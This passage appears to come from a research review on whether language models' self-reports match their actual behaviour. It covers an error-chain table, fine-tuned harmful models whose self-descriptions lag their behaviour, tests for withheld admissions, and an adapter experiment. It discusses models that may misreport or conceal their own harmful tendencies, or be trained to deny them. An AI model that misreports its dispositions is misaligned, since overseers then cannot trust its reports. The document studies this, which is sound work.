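|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model has one disposition, answers and acts under the same settings, and doesn't change because someone asks | Its behavior may depend on the format of the request |
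| 1 | Researchers put what they want to know into a question | The question is about overall resemblance, but the score counts the worst of ten responses |
| 2 | The model interprets the question | It may answer which system it ought to resemble |
| 3 | The model obtains information about its disposition | It may have only a generic picture of AI assistants |
| 4 | The model turns the information into an answer | Two options leave no room for "somewhat harmful" |
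| 5 | Researchers turn the answer into a prediction | They may take "more like the safe system" to mean "rarely harmful" |
| 6 | Disposition, context and chance produce behavior | Prompts that invite harm may bring out behavior that is rare elsewhere |
| 7 | Researchers score the behavior | The judge may count harmless responses as harmful |

Blandfort and Pawar argue that any error must enter at one of these links, because the prediction and the score have only the model's disposition in common. They acknowledge that link 0 may be missing an assumption nobody has stated, and that their list of ways each link can fail is open-ended. They compared this list with those of older fields and found one failure they had missed, from survey research, in which a respondent recalls the right information but weighs it badly.

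A mistaken judge is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 97% for the security model. The mismatch between the question and the score is a more serious problem. As with the corrected trivia models, a worst-of-ten score can be high even if most responses are safe, and the safe description could then be the better match.

But the models trained on financial, medical and sports advice had slightly lower harmfulness scores and nearly always picked the harmful description. They started from the same original model and faced the same prompts and question. So neither the mismatch nor a general habit of choosing the safe option can be the whole explanation.

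The security model's other answers point to link 4. Its self-rating had moved toward misaligned but was still closer to aligned, so it would pick the safe description every time it had to choose. Its self-report probably seemed to lag behind its behavior because the forced choice hid this partial change.

It is unclear why the rating rose so little. The model may have had weak information about its behavior (link 3), or it may have withheld some of that information (link 4). Training may also have confused the model, moving its rating toward the middle. Blandfort and Pawar warn that the same transcript can come from a model that makes up an answer, one that repeats what it learned about assistants, or one that consistently misreports.

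Researchers tested whether models were withholding admissions by using a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model states only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, and the researchers compare its totals for the list with and without the sensitive behavior. This produced no useful predictions in ordinary models, so letting them avoid an open admission didn't help. The method might work better on a model that learned in training to deny something.

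### An experiment to separate the explanations

Atkinson and colleagues came closest to distinguishing these explanations by looking inside the model. For each of 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on the early checkpoint and another on the late one. All 64 adapters led to good choices, but only those on the late checkpoint led to accurate reports. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and, separately, how much it contributed to the reports.

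The similarity between the two patterns of contributions averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.16 to 0.36), where 1 means the patterns are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

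This supports shared computation, with some limits. Every accurate adapter used the late checkpoint, so other effects of longer training may have contributed to the difference. The scores also overlap too much to classify a single model. A model that reports accurately but has a low similarity score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. The training choices also reveal each character's preferences, so a model might store "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise" as a fact about Samsa and use it for both tasks without learning anything about itself.

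A better experiment would use a shift that nobody could predict from the training data. An experimenter could take a model that can already predict its own responses, make two copies, and fine-tune both on the same examples, each in a different random order. The copies would end up with slightly different weights and respond differently to some unrelated prompts, but the examples wouldn't reveal which copy gives which response. Each copy would then predict its own responses and the other's. It should predict its own more accurately only if it has information that the data don't contain.

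The experimenter should select prompts only by whether the copies reliably respond differently to them, not by how well the copies predict responses. The responses to many of these prompts will be close calls that are hard for any model to predict, so the test would need many prompts.

The same training could also give the model a persona that conflicts with its behavior. Suppose the examples introduce the assistant as an adviser who values durability above all, but show it always recommending the cheapest of three products. Suppose also that ordinary assistants recommend the best-reviewed one. If the trained copies choose the cheapest product in new cases, the experimenter can ask them which kind of product they would choose. The table gives the expected results.

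| Explanation | Advantage in predicting itself where the copies differ | Product it predicts | Accuracy on unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computation | Yes | Cheapest | Same as before |
| Learned self-description | No | Most durable | Same as before |
| Inference from training data | No | Cheapest | Same as before |
| Generic prior | No | Best-reviewed | Same as before |
| Unexpressed information | Only with some question formats | Depends on the format | Same as before |
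| Damage | No | No consistent answer | Lower |

Each explanation predicts a different row, though a real model could show a mixture. An advantage in the first column would be strong evidence that a copy's reports depend on its own weights, not just on its training data. It would not establish second-order computation, because a copy could gain that advantage by simulating the response.
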